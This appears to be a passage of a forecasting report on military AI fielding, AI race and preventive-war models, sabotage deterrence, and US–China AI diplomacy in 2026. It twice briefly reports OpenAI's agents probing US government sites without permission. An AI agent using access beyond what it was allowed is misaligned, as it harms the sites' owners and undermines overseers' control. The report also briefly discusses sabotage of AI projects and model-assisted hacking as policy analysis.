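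Gilli and Gilli also misjudged drones. They told Gady in 2019 that the debate on drone warfare had "almost completely faded away", since drones were vulnerable to basic countermeasures and most countries lacked the infrastructure to use them. They were right about the countermeasures, but they generalised from complex, American-style drones, and cheaper ones soon mattered more. A planner can reduce this risk by writing down the relevant features before looking up any dates: who will sell the technology, what it costs, and how much a force has to reorganise. The forecast should then give the range across all the matching cases.

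### What forces are doing with AI now

SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm peace research institute, lists AI-assisted targeting and autonomous weapons among the technologies that forces now use routinely in armed conflicts. Project Maven shows how long one such system took to spread. The Pentagon set it up in April 2017 to find objects in drone video, and eight months later US forces were making a first, narrow use of its software against Islamic State. NATO bought a later version in 2025, eight years after the project began.

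Ukraine has fielded AI without a frontier developer of its own. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* reports that Ukrainian forces used software from the American company Palantir to combine commercial satellite images with classified intelligence, which helped them strike Russian positions during the liberation of Kherson in 2022. Ukraine also improvised small attack drones when Western weapons arrived too slowly, and Goxho (2026) expects its factories to make seven million drones this year. People still steer most of these drones, so the figure doesn't measure AI use. The war gives Ukraine fresh data and constant testing, and it gives officers a strong reason to change their methods, so a state at peace will probably adopt military AI more slowly.

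Israel has used two AI systems, Lavender and Gospel, to select targets from satellite images, intercepted messages and drone footage. This shows that Israel has adopted the systems, but a military can also adopt a system that picks the wrong targets, so adoption and effectiveness need separate forecasts.

Observers disagree about whether American policy is becoming more cautious. *Speed Over Caution* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes the June memorandum as a shift from cautious governance to rapid adoption, while Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) groups it with an order on AI security as a sign of more caution. The memorandum supports both readings, since it orders faster buying and more testing. For a forecast, it matters more whether agencies carried out those orders. The deadlines were 3 September and 3 October 2026, and a planner can check for the revised weapons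 directive and the new buying rules, although some of the other results may stay classified.

Public evidence about China is stronger on intentions than on use. The Belfer Center reports that in 2020 China made "intelligentization", the use of AI and other advanced technologies throughout its forces, an official aim in its plan to modernise the military by 2035. Chinese law can compel companies to help the security services, which should make it easier for the state to obtain models. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University have used DeepSeek's model to generate military simulations, but this does not show that any military unit uses them.

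The Chinese military publishes some of its tenders and contract awards, which can show what its offices want to buy and what they have bought. These records don't show whether a purchase is used in operations, and they are unlikely to include the most sensitive purchases. A count of AI contracts is therefore best treated as an early sign of fielding, which may come several years later.

Smaller states can license commercial models instead of building their own. Google, Meta and OpenAI once banned military use of their models but have lifted the bans. However, relying on a supplier's terms can be a serious weakness. The White House wants contracts or other measures to ensure that no company can disable or secretly alter an AI system that American forces depend on. Few small states could get such a promise from an American supplier, and the June order against Anthropic showed that Washington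 could override one. This gives small states a reason to prefer open-weight models.

States can still buy drones and similar products quickly when they arrive ready to use. Small Wars Journal's *Africa’s Drone Revolution, By the Numbers* (2026) describes a dataset of 1,959 drones that 34 African countries have bought since 1980, more than half of them since 2020. An AI company that sold a complete system, with hardware, training and support, could spare the buyer much of the work needed to put a model alone to use.

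### Could AI agents do the integration themselves?

If agents can write software, they might also clean a ministry's data, connect a model to its old systems and write the tests. States would then field AI systems faster as models improved. Fielding might get faster even without agents, since Ding and Dafoe mention some evidence that productivity gains have come sooner with newer general-purpose technologies.

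How much time AI agents save in fielding a military system depends on which steps they can speed up. Suppose a force takes 48 months, doing one step at a time: six months to prepare data, nine to get a secure network approved, 12 to integrate the software, nine to test it, and 12 for training and doctrine. If agents do the data and integration work four times as fast, those 18 months fall to 4.5, which cuts the total by 28%, to 34.5 months. Even if agents did that work instantly, the other steps would still take 30 months.

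Agents are not yet reliable at every part of this work. OpenAI's agents, for example, did worst at writing the code that serves models to users, which resembles integration work. Military systems are likely to be harder, because much of their software is old, secret and missing from the agents' training data. Officials also have to test and approve an agent before giving it access to the secure network. They have reason to be careful, since OpenAI's agents probed US government sites without permission in 2026.

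Other steps depend on authority. Agents could draft much of the training curriculum that the White House ordered, but they can't decide which officer answers for a mistaken strike or persuade an admiral to give up control. Frequent new models also require more testing. If approval takes nine months and a better model appears every six, each model is already out of date when it is approved. Agents could repeat the technical tests automatically, but someone still has to judge whether the results are good enough.

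For now, forecasters can reasonably assume that agents cut fielding time by up to about a quarter for office and intelligence software, and by little for weapons and command. They would have reason to raise that figure if several forces reported a sharp fall in the time between a model's release and its approval for classified work.

States can probably put AI to use fastest in hacking. A state that already has a hacking unit has the people, computers and legal authority it needs, and the model fits into work the unit already does. Kimi K3's weights came out in late July 2026. If such a unit needed eight months to start using the model, as Project Maven did, it could have Kimi K3 in use by about the end of March 2027. A state without a hacking unit would have to build one first.

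### A checklist for a named state

1. What exactly would the state use AI for, and which unit would use it? A forecast for "the military" as a whole is too vague to score.
2. Who supplies the model, and could that supplier or its government cut it off in a crisis?
3. Does the unit have suitable data, and chips to run the model on a network where that data can legally go?
4. How many ordinary software and AI engineers can the force hire, call up or reach through contractors?
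5. Whose job or authority would change? If senior officers would lose control, use the carrier and naval radio cases and allow for a decade or more.
6. Has the force tested the system against an opponent who jams, deceives or attacks it?
7. Is the state at war or expecting one soon? If so, shorten the estimate, but only for uses that the war requires.
8. What is the best evidence so far: a speech, a tender, a contract, an exercise or an operation? Only the last counts as fielding.

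## Working out when fast or uneven progress leads to racing or preventive action

A forecast that a rival will field a capability by a certain date can change what other states do before then. They may cut corners on safety to field it first, or attack while they still have the advantage. Economists and political scientists have built simple models of both reactions. The models show which conditions make racing or attack more likely, and a planner can estimate some of those conditions, but the models cannot give a probability of war.

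### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level c, drawn at random from between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that hits everyone.

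A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − e to every other team, where e measures the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to all of them. If e is 0, the teams don't care who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it is now ε more likely to cause a disaster. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

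(ε/μ) × s × e = ε/n, which gives s = μ/(e × n)

When two bitter rivals (e = 1) race with μ = 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and half of these races end in disaster. The table gives the chance of disaster in other cases, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| Teams, enmity and skill range | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
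|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, μ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

More teams and more enmity usually raise the risk. Knowledge of teams' skill usually raises it too, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A team that knows it is weak takes risks with safety, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its own safety to stay ahead. But in the last row, where enmity is low and skill matters less, full knowledge is safer than private knowledge. Extra teams can also reduce the risk if skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win.

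The model's most doubtful assumption for AI is that the first team to finish wins everything. If China matches each American capability about six months later, finishing first gains only a six-month lead, and losing does less harm than in the model. The assumption fits better if the leader can use those months to gain a lasting advantage, such as by destroying a rival's weapons or speeding up its own research so much that nobody can catch up.

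### What changes when luck plays a part

Armstrong and colleagues also assume that the best score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop that assumption. In their model of two states, the chance that state 1 wins depends on how far its score k₁ is ahead of its rival's score k₂:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

Here e is the mathematical constant (about 2.718), not enmity, and m is the race's decisiveness. A state with a lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time if m is 1, 77% if m is 6 and 98% if m is 20.

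Decisiveness matters because a state has little reason to give up safety for a small lead that luck could easily cancel. It also changes the earlier result about information. When states learn each other's capabilities, those that find they are far apart compete less hard, while those that find they are close cut safety sharply. In a very decisive race, the second effect is stronger and openness is dangerous, as Armstrong and colleagues found. In a less decisive race, the first effect is stronger, so public knowledge is safer than private knowledge. The switch comes at m = 6 in the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot.

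The atomic bomb shows how decisiveness can change during a project. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942, the Americans had stopped publishing and could forecast fairly well how long the work would take. They later went ahead with the first test although some physicists still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere.

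The evidence is mixed on how decisive the AI race is. Extra compute improves models fairly predictably, which suggests a decisive race. But the leading Chinese company keeps changing, so a company with a small lead does not reliably win the next round. Nobody has measured m for AI, so a planner who wants to know whether more openness would help has to judge its value.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser, as well as the winner, can cause a disaster. Both sides then spend less on safety, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. This version fits AI better than the original, since a model can do damage during training or testing, long before anyone has won. OpenAI's agents, for example, probed government sites while the company was still developing its models.

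The effect of the gap's size depends partly on how hostile the rivals are. According to Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that is behind will hold back a risky technology until it catches up if the rivals are only moderately hostile or if it is not very capable. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise the related finding that a wider gap lowers the risk when hostility is low and raises it when hostility is high. An export control that lengthens China's lag could therefore reduce the risk in a mild rivalry but increase it in a bitter one.

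### The missile gap

States race against their estimate of a rival, and the estimate can be badly wrong. In October 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead and could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. John F. Kennedy made the supposed missile gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. By 1961, when the Americans learned they had been mistaken, they had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

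Emery-Xu and colleagues use their model to explain the episode. Khrushchev wanted the Americans to think they were too far behind to compete. But he never showed them the missiles, so they only suspected they were losing, and in the model a state with that suspicion takes more risks. The researchers think he might have avoided the race by proving his claims, which he could not do because the claims were false. A government that boasts about its AI without letting anyone test it could provoke a similar response.

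The figures also show that the buildup had causes other than the mistake. The United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, over 95% of them added after it learned the truth. Programmes that the scare had helped to start already had budgets, factories and supporters, and the real rivalry continued. The atomic bomb project also went on after Germany's defeat was plain, although Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. Correcting a wrong estimate of a rival's AI may therefore do little to slow the response once governments have committed money to it.

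The missile gap is an imperfect test of the race model because it was largely a race to build more of a known weapon, while the model describes a race to invent a dangerous new one. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose it as one of four cases to illustrate the effects of information, so its fit with the model isn't strong evidence for the model.

AI analysts can similarly mislead governments through their choice of measure. A small gap in test scores makes the race sound close even if the lag in months is long, and in the models, the leader cuts safety most when the race is close.

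### Does talk of a race help to cause one?

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that describing AI development as a race can do harm even if no race exists. If officials believe that the winner takes everything, they will be less willing to test systems carefully or cooperate with rivals. Their rivals hear the same language and prepare to compete. In the race models' terms, this language increases both the enmity between the teams and their belief that a small lead will decide the outcome.

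Nobody has measured how much talk of a race actually makes states compete. Governments that talk this way usually have other reasons to compete, and the United States and China would be rivals in AI even if their officials never called it a race. The argument is most convincing when the talk goes beyond the evidence. Emery-Xu and colleagues warned in 2023 that unfounded hype about rapid and certain progress could lead states to take needless risks, and they cited experts who thought that human-level AI was decades away. Progress since then has been fast, which makes that example weaker. But no one has shown that the first state to reach some level of AI would keep its advantage, so it is still an assumption that the race can be won.

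### Why a declining state might attack first

A state can respond to a rival's progress by racing or by starting a preventive war. Political scientists have studied preventive war for much longer. War destroys things that both sides want, so some division of those things should leave both better off than fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why states sometimes fail to agree on such a division.

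One reason states disagree about who would win a war is that they hide their strength. Before the war of 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff, who had much better intelligence, put Japan's chances at 50% if it attacked immediately. Japan could not correct the Russians without giving away its plans. Unreleased AI models could create the same kind of disagreement.

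The other reason is a commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger cannot bind itself to keep today's bargain once it can demand more. The declining state may then attack even though both sides agree about who is stronger and know each other's aims. Fearon stresses that the declining state only has to fear the peace terms it will get when it is weaker, not a later invasion.

*Applications*, from a university course on MIT OpenCourseWare, illustrates this with a two-period model. State A is rising and state B is declining. In each period they divide something worth 1. A would win a war with probability p₁ in the first period and p₂ in the second. The winner of a war in the first period keeps everything in both periods, and each side loses c by fighting.

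1. In the second period, B would get 1 − p₂ − c from fighting, so A can demand everything except that amount.
2. In the first period, the most A can offer B is the whole prize, which is worth 1. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + (1 − p₂ − c) to B.
3. Attacking in the first period is worth 2(1 − p₁) − c to B.
4. B attacks if 2(1 − p₁) − c is greater than 2 − p₂ − c. This simplifies to p₂ > 2p₁.

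So B attacks if A's chance of winning is about to more than double. The table shows the calculation for a slow shift and a fast one, both with c = 0.1.

| | Slow shift | Fast shift |
|---|---|---|
| A's chance of winning in each period | 40%, then 50% | 40%, then 90% |
| What B gets by attacking now | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| The most B can get from peace | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Result | B accepts 0.7 now and 0.4 later | B attacks |

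In the fast case, the war leaves both sides worse off than a deal would. If A took only 0.4 in each period, A would get 0.8 and B would get 1.2, compared with 0.7 and 1.1 from fighting. But A could take the entire prize in the second period, so B has no reason to believe A's promise not to.

The cost of war drops out of the two-period rule because B bears it either way, by fighting or by accepting worse terms later. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a better rule for rivals that expect to deal with each other for a long time. Let d be the share of the prize that war destroys, and Δ the rise in A's chance of winning from one period to the next. If both states are patient, B attacks when

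Δ × (1 − d) > d

If war destroys 10% of what is at stake, B attacks when A's chance of winning is about to rise by more than 11 percentage points. If war destroys 30%, the rise has to exceed 43 points. If war destroys half or more, no rise is large enough, because a probability cannot rise by more than 100 points. Under this rule, B therefore has no reason to start a preventive war that both sides expect to go nuclear and destroy most of what they value.

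The speed of a shift in power matters as much as its size. Suppose AI will raise a state's chance of winning a war by 50 percentage points, and war would destroy 10% of what the two sides are fighting over. If the shift is spread evenly over ten years, it is five points a year, and the rivals can adjust their bargain each year without fighting. If the whole shift comes in one year, the declining state attacks. Powell finds the same mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power, behind several kinds of war that others had treated separately.

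The historical record supports a weaker version of this claim. In 1914, German leaders feared that Russia's army was growing too strong, which made them more willing to risk a war. But they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would give way over Serbia. Fearon concludes that the preventive motive probably made war more likely in combination with other causes, but did not cause it alone. A forecaster should treat a fast shift in power as making a crisis more dangerous, and look separately for what might start the crisis.

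### How much could AI shift power, and how fast?

This rule concerns shifts in who would win a war, so a new model matters only once a military force has fielded it. Fielding usually takes years, which makes the shift more gradual and preventive war less likely.

*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes a case in which the shift would be fast. If AI made research on detecting submarines ten times faster by 2030, the field would make a century's worth of progress by 2040. Missile submarines deter a nuclear attack because an enemy cannot find them, and the United States is building a class of 12 that it means to use for decades. This is only an illustration, and it assumes that sensors are built and fitted as fast as the science advances. But a country that expected this would have a reason to act before its submarines could be found.

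Fearon doubts that AI could remove the threat of nuclear retaliation. In his chapter in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, he argues that even a state with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals people at most mental tasks, could not count on destroying a rival's nuclear forces in a first strike. He reasons that the state could never rehearse the attack, and that the rival could use decoys, move its weapons at random or keep its systems off networks. If he is right, war between nuclear powers would still be highly destructive, which makes open war between them less likely under Powell's rule.

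In the same volume, Karl Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe. If they expect a rival to gain a disarming first strike, they may attack preventively even though the expectation is a fantasy. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* uses Fearon's theory to reach a similar conclusion. It claims that the commitment problem in particular creates a significant risk of war before one state builds superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. This claim depends on leaders believing both that the shift in power will be enormous and that they can still stop it.

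Two other contributors to the volume disagree about whether faster progress would help. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which nobody knows how close a rival is, so a faster and more open race could be more stable. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger because it pushes companies and governments to neglect safety and security. The race models suggest that greater openness would help only if a small lead is not decisive. Powell's rule supports Brundage, since the same total shift in power is more dangerous when it happens quickly. A shorter period of uncertainty would have to make miscalculation much less likely to offset that added danger.

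### Deterrence by sabotage

If open war is too destructive, a state could attack a rival's AI project instead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang base a theory of deterrence on this idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that no great power will let another gain control of a vastly superior AI, or lose control of one, and that each can stop the other's project by sabotage. Knowing this, each should hold back. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Possible attacks range from bribing insiders to corrupt a training run, to cyberattacks on chips and power plants, to missile strikes on data centres.

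The threat of sabotage should deter the leader from an all-out effort if the expected delay is longer than the lead it would gain. Suppose the effort would add six months to its lead, and successful sabotage would set it back 12 months. If the rival has a 50% chance of noticing in time and its attack has a 60% chance of working, the expected delay is 0.5 × 0.6 × 12 = 3.6 months, so the leader will probably go ahead. If those chances are 90% and 80%, the expected delay is 8.6 months, and the threat should work. These figures are invented, and the calculation leaves out the risk that sabotage leads to war.

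Critics object that the first probability is low. Much AI progress comes from better methods, which satellites cannot detect. Even METR, with access to Anthropic's internal data, could estimate only roughly how much the company's research had sped up. A foreign intelligence agency would usually know less. No test marks the point at which an AI project becomes intolerable, so it is also unclear which result should trigger an attack.

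The second probability may be low too. A developer can spread its work over several sites and keep copies of its model weights elsewhere, so attacking the data centre after training may achieve very little.

Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that a rival can sabotage an AI project without perfect information or a perfect attack. The largest training sites are visible from space, and AI companies are poorly protected against foreign spies. Sabotage only has to slow a project, and an attacker can try again. They suggest that states keep such attacks from escalating by making clear in advance how they would respond to different threats, and by building data centres far from cities.

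Their answer is more convincing for a huge training run than for a new method or a finished model. It also creates a new problem. Mueller lists three ways to avert an attack on an AI project: protect it so that the attack fails, threaten to retaliate, or reassure the rival. Protection is the obvious choice for a company that wants to stop thieves as well as saboteurs, but a rival can no longer gain leverage by threatening to attack a well-protected project. Retaliation is hard to threaten when the victim may be unable to prove who tampered with its training run.

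Covert sabotage is more plausible than a stable system of deterrence. It requires little of the attacker and is easy to deny. Unlike the war in Powell's model, it does not end the contest, because the victim can rebuild. A planner should allow for unexplained delays at a leading project and for new secrecy about where companies train. That secrecy would make every later estimate of the lag less reliable.

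### When more investment favours the defender

The danger also depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders. Fearon shows how an advantage to striking first narrows the range of deals both sides would accept. Suppose state A wins a war against state B 60% of the time if it strikes first and 45% of the time if it strikes second, and each side loses the equivalent of 10% of the prize by fighting. A will accept no less than 50% of the prize, and B will give up no more than 55%. If the advantage of striking first grew from 15 percentage points to more than 20, at least one side would want to attack under any division.

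In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that the same technology can favour attackers at first and defenders later, as both sides invest more. For example, when two armies are small, adding soldiers to both helps the invader, who can slip through gaps in the defender's line. Once the defender has enough soldiers to cover the border, adding more to both sides makes an invasion harder.

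Software flaws follow a similar pattern. An attacker can use a flaw only if it finds the flaw and the defender does not. If a program has 100 flaws and the two sides search independently, the number the attacker can use is

100 × (attacker's chance of finding a flaw) × (1 − defender's chance of finding it)

| Each side's chance of finding a given flaw | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
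| 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 1 |

As both sides' tools improve, the number first rises and then falls. The formula is a simplification. If both sides use the same model, they tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender. New software adds flaws, which helps the attacker.

How much a weaker state gains from obtaining a hacking model late depends on what the defender did in the meantime. Suppose a system starts with 100 flaws and the late state's model finds half of those still unfixed. The state can use five flaws against a defender that has already used a better model to find and fix 90% of them, but 45 against one that has fixed only 10%. A bank with a large security team and a small-town hospital may therefore face very different threats from the same downloaded model.

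Fixes also have to reach the machines that need them. If the defender's supplier finds 90% of the flaws but only half of the fixes get there, the late state can use about 28 of the flaws. The real number may be higher, because attackers can learn from a published fix where the flaw was, which is how GLM-5.3 could attack Firefox.

The lag between the leader and its followers helps defenders only if they use it to fix vulnerabilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) recommends restricting or delaying wide access to capabilities that favour attackers while strengthening AI-based defence. Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument supports this approach for software, where a fix can be copied everywhere. It is less reassuring in fields such as biotechnology, where defenders may need years to develop and distribute a vaccine. Even if a capability reaches weaker states late,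 attackers could still have the advantage when it arrives.

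## Judging when states will cooperate, and how the identity of the leaders matters

States that fear a race or a preventive attack can also try to agree on limits. Whether they succeed depends on who leads in AI, how large the lead is, and whether each side can check that the other complies. Most states rely on models from American and Chinese companies, so a deal between Washington and Beijing could change what other states can obtain.

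### Who leads, and what a government can promise

Governments ran the first nuclear weapons programmes, so a leader who signed a treaty could order the laboratories to obey it. But companies lead AI development, so a government can promise on their behalf only what it has the domestic powers to enforce.

A government can promise most about its own conduct, such as how its military uses AI. It can also make promises where it already has legal authority. When the US government cut off foreign access to Anthropic's strongest models in June 2026, it showed that it can quickly stop a company from exporting a model. But Congress has passed no law limiting the size of models that companies train in the United States. A president who offered China such a limit would have to persuade Congress to pass one, or interpret an emergency law broadly and hope the courts allowed it. Otherwise, he could only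 offer to ask companies to limit their models voluntarily.

Even a ratified treaty can take years to reach private firms. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets international inspectors into commercial chemical plants. The United States ratified it in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the necessary law until October 1998, and inspectors first visited an American commercial plant in 2000.

Beijing can compel its companies more easily than Washington can, so it could make a broader promise, but outsiders would probably find that promise harder to check. American companies let outside groups test their models, and their employees can resign and talk to the press. A treaty could bind a government-run project more easily than a company, but the project would be more secretive.

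Companies can also slow down without a treaty, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when they paused some training in 2026. But agreeing on a common pace would be legally risky, because American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit output.

The number of leaders matters too. If each party to an agreement has a 90% chance of keeping it for a year, independently of the others, the chance that all keep it is 81% with two parties, 59% with five and 35% with ten. The United States and China do nearly all the world's frontier training, which favours a deal between the two. Such a deal could hold only until a third country caught up, but no other country has the compute to do that soon.

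Much of the current diplomacy between the US and China depends on Trump and Xi personally. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen in November that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Democrats had just won both chambers of Congress, and Guo Shan of Hutong Research told CNA that Trump now had less room to deliver what he had promised. A formal treaty would need approval from two-thirds of the Senate. President Carter signed the SALT II missile treaty in 1979, but the Senate never voted on it. Trump's term ends in January 2029, so a three-year forecast has to allow for a successor with different views.

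### Does a wide lead make agreement easier?

One argument is that a leader far ahead can afford caution. If the leader stops for p months, its remaining lead is roughly

L − p × r

where L is the lead in months and r is the follower's speed during the pause, as a fraction of its usual speed. With a six-month lead, a three-month pause leaves three months if the follower keeps its pace. If the follower depends on copying the leader and slows to half speed, four and a half months remain. A leader with a one-month lead has no such room.

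The opposing argument is that leaders negotiate seriously only near parity. A state far ahead gains little from limits on itself, and a state far behind does not want a treaty that keeps it behind. The nuclear record offers a rough test of both arguments.

| Year | Balance | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | United States about nine bombs, Soviet Union none | Baruch Plan: international control of atomic energy | Soviet Union refused |
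| 1963 | United States far ahead | Ban on nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | Both signed |
| 1964 | United States far ahead | Freeze on long-range missiles and bombers | Soviet Union refused |
| 1968 | United States ahead, Soviet Union catching up | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Both signed |
| 1972 | Rough parity | SALT I: freeze on missile launchers, limits on missile defences | Both signed |

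Under the Baruch Plan, which the United States proposed in June 1946, an international authority would have controlled the world's uranium mines and atomic plants, and no state could have vetoed punishment for a breach. The United States would have given up its bombs only once the controls were working. Five days later, the Soviet Union proposed the reverse order, with the bombs destroyed first. The plan won a vote in a UN commission that December, 10–0 with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it went no further. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

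The United States was ahead when it made the offers in 1946 and 1964, and the Soviet Union turned them down. This counts against the claim that states with a large lead won't negotiate. However, historians still argue about whether Washington expected Moscow to accept in 1946, and if it expected a refusal, that offer is weak evidence that it was willing to negotiate.

The parity argument better explains when followers accept limits. Moscow rejected a freeze in 1964, when it was far behind, and accepted one in 1972, when it had more land-based missiles than the United States but fewer warheads. Verification had also changed. Washington had wanted inspections in 1964, but under SALT I each side used its own satellites to count the other's launchers. Counting launchers left a large gap, because each missile could carry several warheads and the number of warheads kept rising.

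The 1963 test ban does not fit the parity argument. Both sides signed it despite a wide gap, probably because it did not freeze that gap, since they could keep testing underground and building weapons. The size of the lead therefore seems to matter a great deal for limits on strength and much less for limits on dangerous side effects.

A freeze on AI capability is unlikely while China is about six months behind, and Beijing would have as much reason as Washington to refuse one. A channel for reporting accidents is much easier to agree on because neither side has to give up any capability. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in June 1963, when the United States was far ahead.

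Leaders act on how large they believe the capability gap is. Kyle Chan told AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him more leeway to approve AI talks, but that an arms control treaty was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" (The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). The timing doesn't fit well with near parity as the cause of the autumn talks, because Trump and Xi had agreed to a formal AI dialogue in May, when CAISI put China's best tested model eight months behind. In July, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) described a lead that had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks" after new Chinese releases.

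### A shared interest in keeping others out

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, had a different motive. Washington and Moscow were rivals, but neither wanted more states to have nuclear weapons, and they submitted identical drafts in 1967. The treaty recognised five nuclear powers. The other members agreed to inspections in return for help with civilian nuclear energy and a promise that the nuclear powers would pursue disarmament. President Kennedy had warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. Nine have it today, partly because of the treaty and partly because of alliances and the cost of a bomb. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

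The AI talks contain a hint of the same interest. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thought future discussions could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors.

Acting on that interest would be harder than it was with uranium. Chinese companies gain foreign users by publishing weights, so Beijing would have to give up an advantage that Washington does not share. The two governments could stop only new releases, perhaps only of models above some level of hacking or biological capability. States that rely on open models would want something in return, such as guaranteed access to models on foreign servers. A planner in such a state should therefore watch for a US–China agreement on open weights as closely as for a new export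 rule.

### What inspectors could check

| What an agreement might limit | How to check it | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Large data centres | Satellite images, power use, visits | An image cannot show what the chips are calculating |
| Advanced chips | A register kept from the factory onwards | Chips already smuggled or made in secret |
| Large training runs | Comparing the chips' records with declared work | Inspectors would need access to trade secrets |
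| Better methods | Nothing reliable | An idea has no physical trace |
| Copies of weights | Nothing reliable | A file can be copied and hidden in minutes |
| Military use without human control | Nothing reliable from outside | The hardware may look the same |

A chip register would start with a large gap, because the low and high ends of Epoch AI's estimate of chips smuggled into China differ by about 1.3 million H100-equivalents. A training run of 10^26 FLOP, about five times the usual estimate for GPT-4, would take roughly 32,500 H100s running for 90 days at 40% of their peak speed. A difference of 1.3 million is enough chips for about 40 such runs at once.

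Falling training costs make the problem worse every year. Suppose an agreement bans models that take C FLOP to train today, and inspectors can reliably find only runs larger than D. If algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of a each year, the ban can be enforced for

t = ln(C/D) / ln(a)

years. Take C as 10^26 and D as 10^24, which is an invented limit.

| Efficiency gain a year | Life of the agreement |
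|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 2.6 years |
| 10 times | 2.0 years |

At the tenfold rate, the run that needs 32,500 chips and about 23 megawatts today would need 325 chips and about 230 kilowatts in two years. That hardware could fit in an ordinary office building, and better chips would reduce the requirements further.

A fixed limit in FLOP would let the most capable permitted model improve every year. Lowering the limit each year would eventually extend it to ordinary commercial work that nobody could inspect. Nuclear inspectors have an easier task. The International Atomic Energy Agency has long used 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as the amount that might make a bomb, and advances in physics have not cut that amount tenfold every year. An AI agreement therefore needs regular renegotiation, and a forecaster should not assume that one signed in 2027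 would still constrain anyone in 2030.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

After Trump's visit to Beijing in May, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI, the South China Morning Post reported. Fudan University (2026) considered the dialogue's long-term prospects promising, while DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* described progress as uneven and the promise of the new channels as uncertain.

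The September summit in Washington produced two commitments that both the US and Chinese governments put in writing: a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two official texts, which nearly match, though the White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and Beijing "in November 2026".

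China's Commerce Ministry said that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead the AI dialogue as part of the trade talks and had already held a first session, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Trade talks bring senior officials together often, but this arrangement also ties AI safety to tariffs, so a trade dispute could interrupt the dialogue. The current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

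The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) treated the November exchange as the leaders' own meeting at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. They met there on 19 November. If a separate working session was due, neither government's account of Shenzhen shows that it took place, though the White House had not published its account when CNA wrote.

The best-known result of the Shenzhen talks is weaker than the headlines suggest. Bessent told CNBC the next day that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*), but no written statement released afterward includes this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Xinhua reported only that Xi had urged both countries to keep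 AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

| Subject | What both governments have published | What one side has claimed | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
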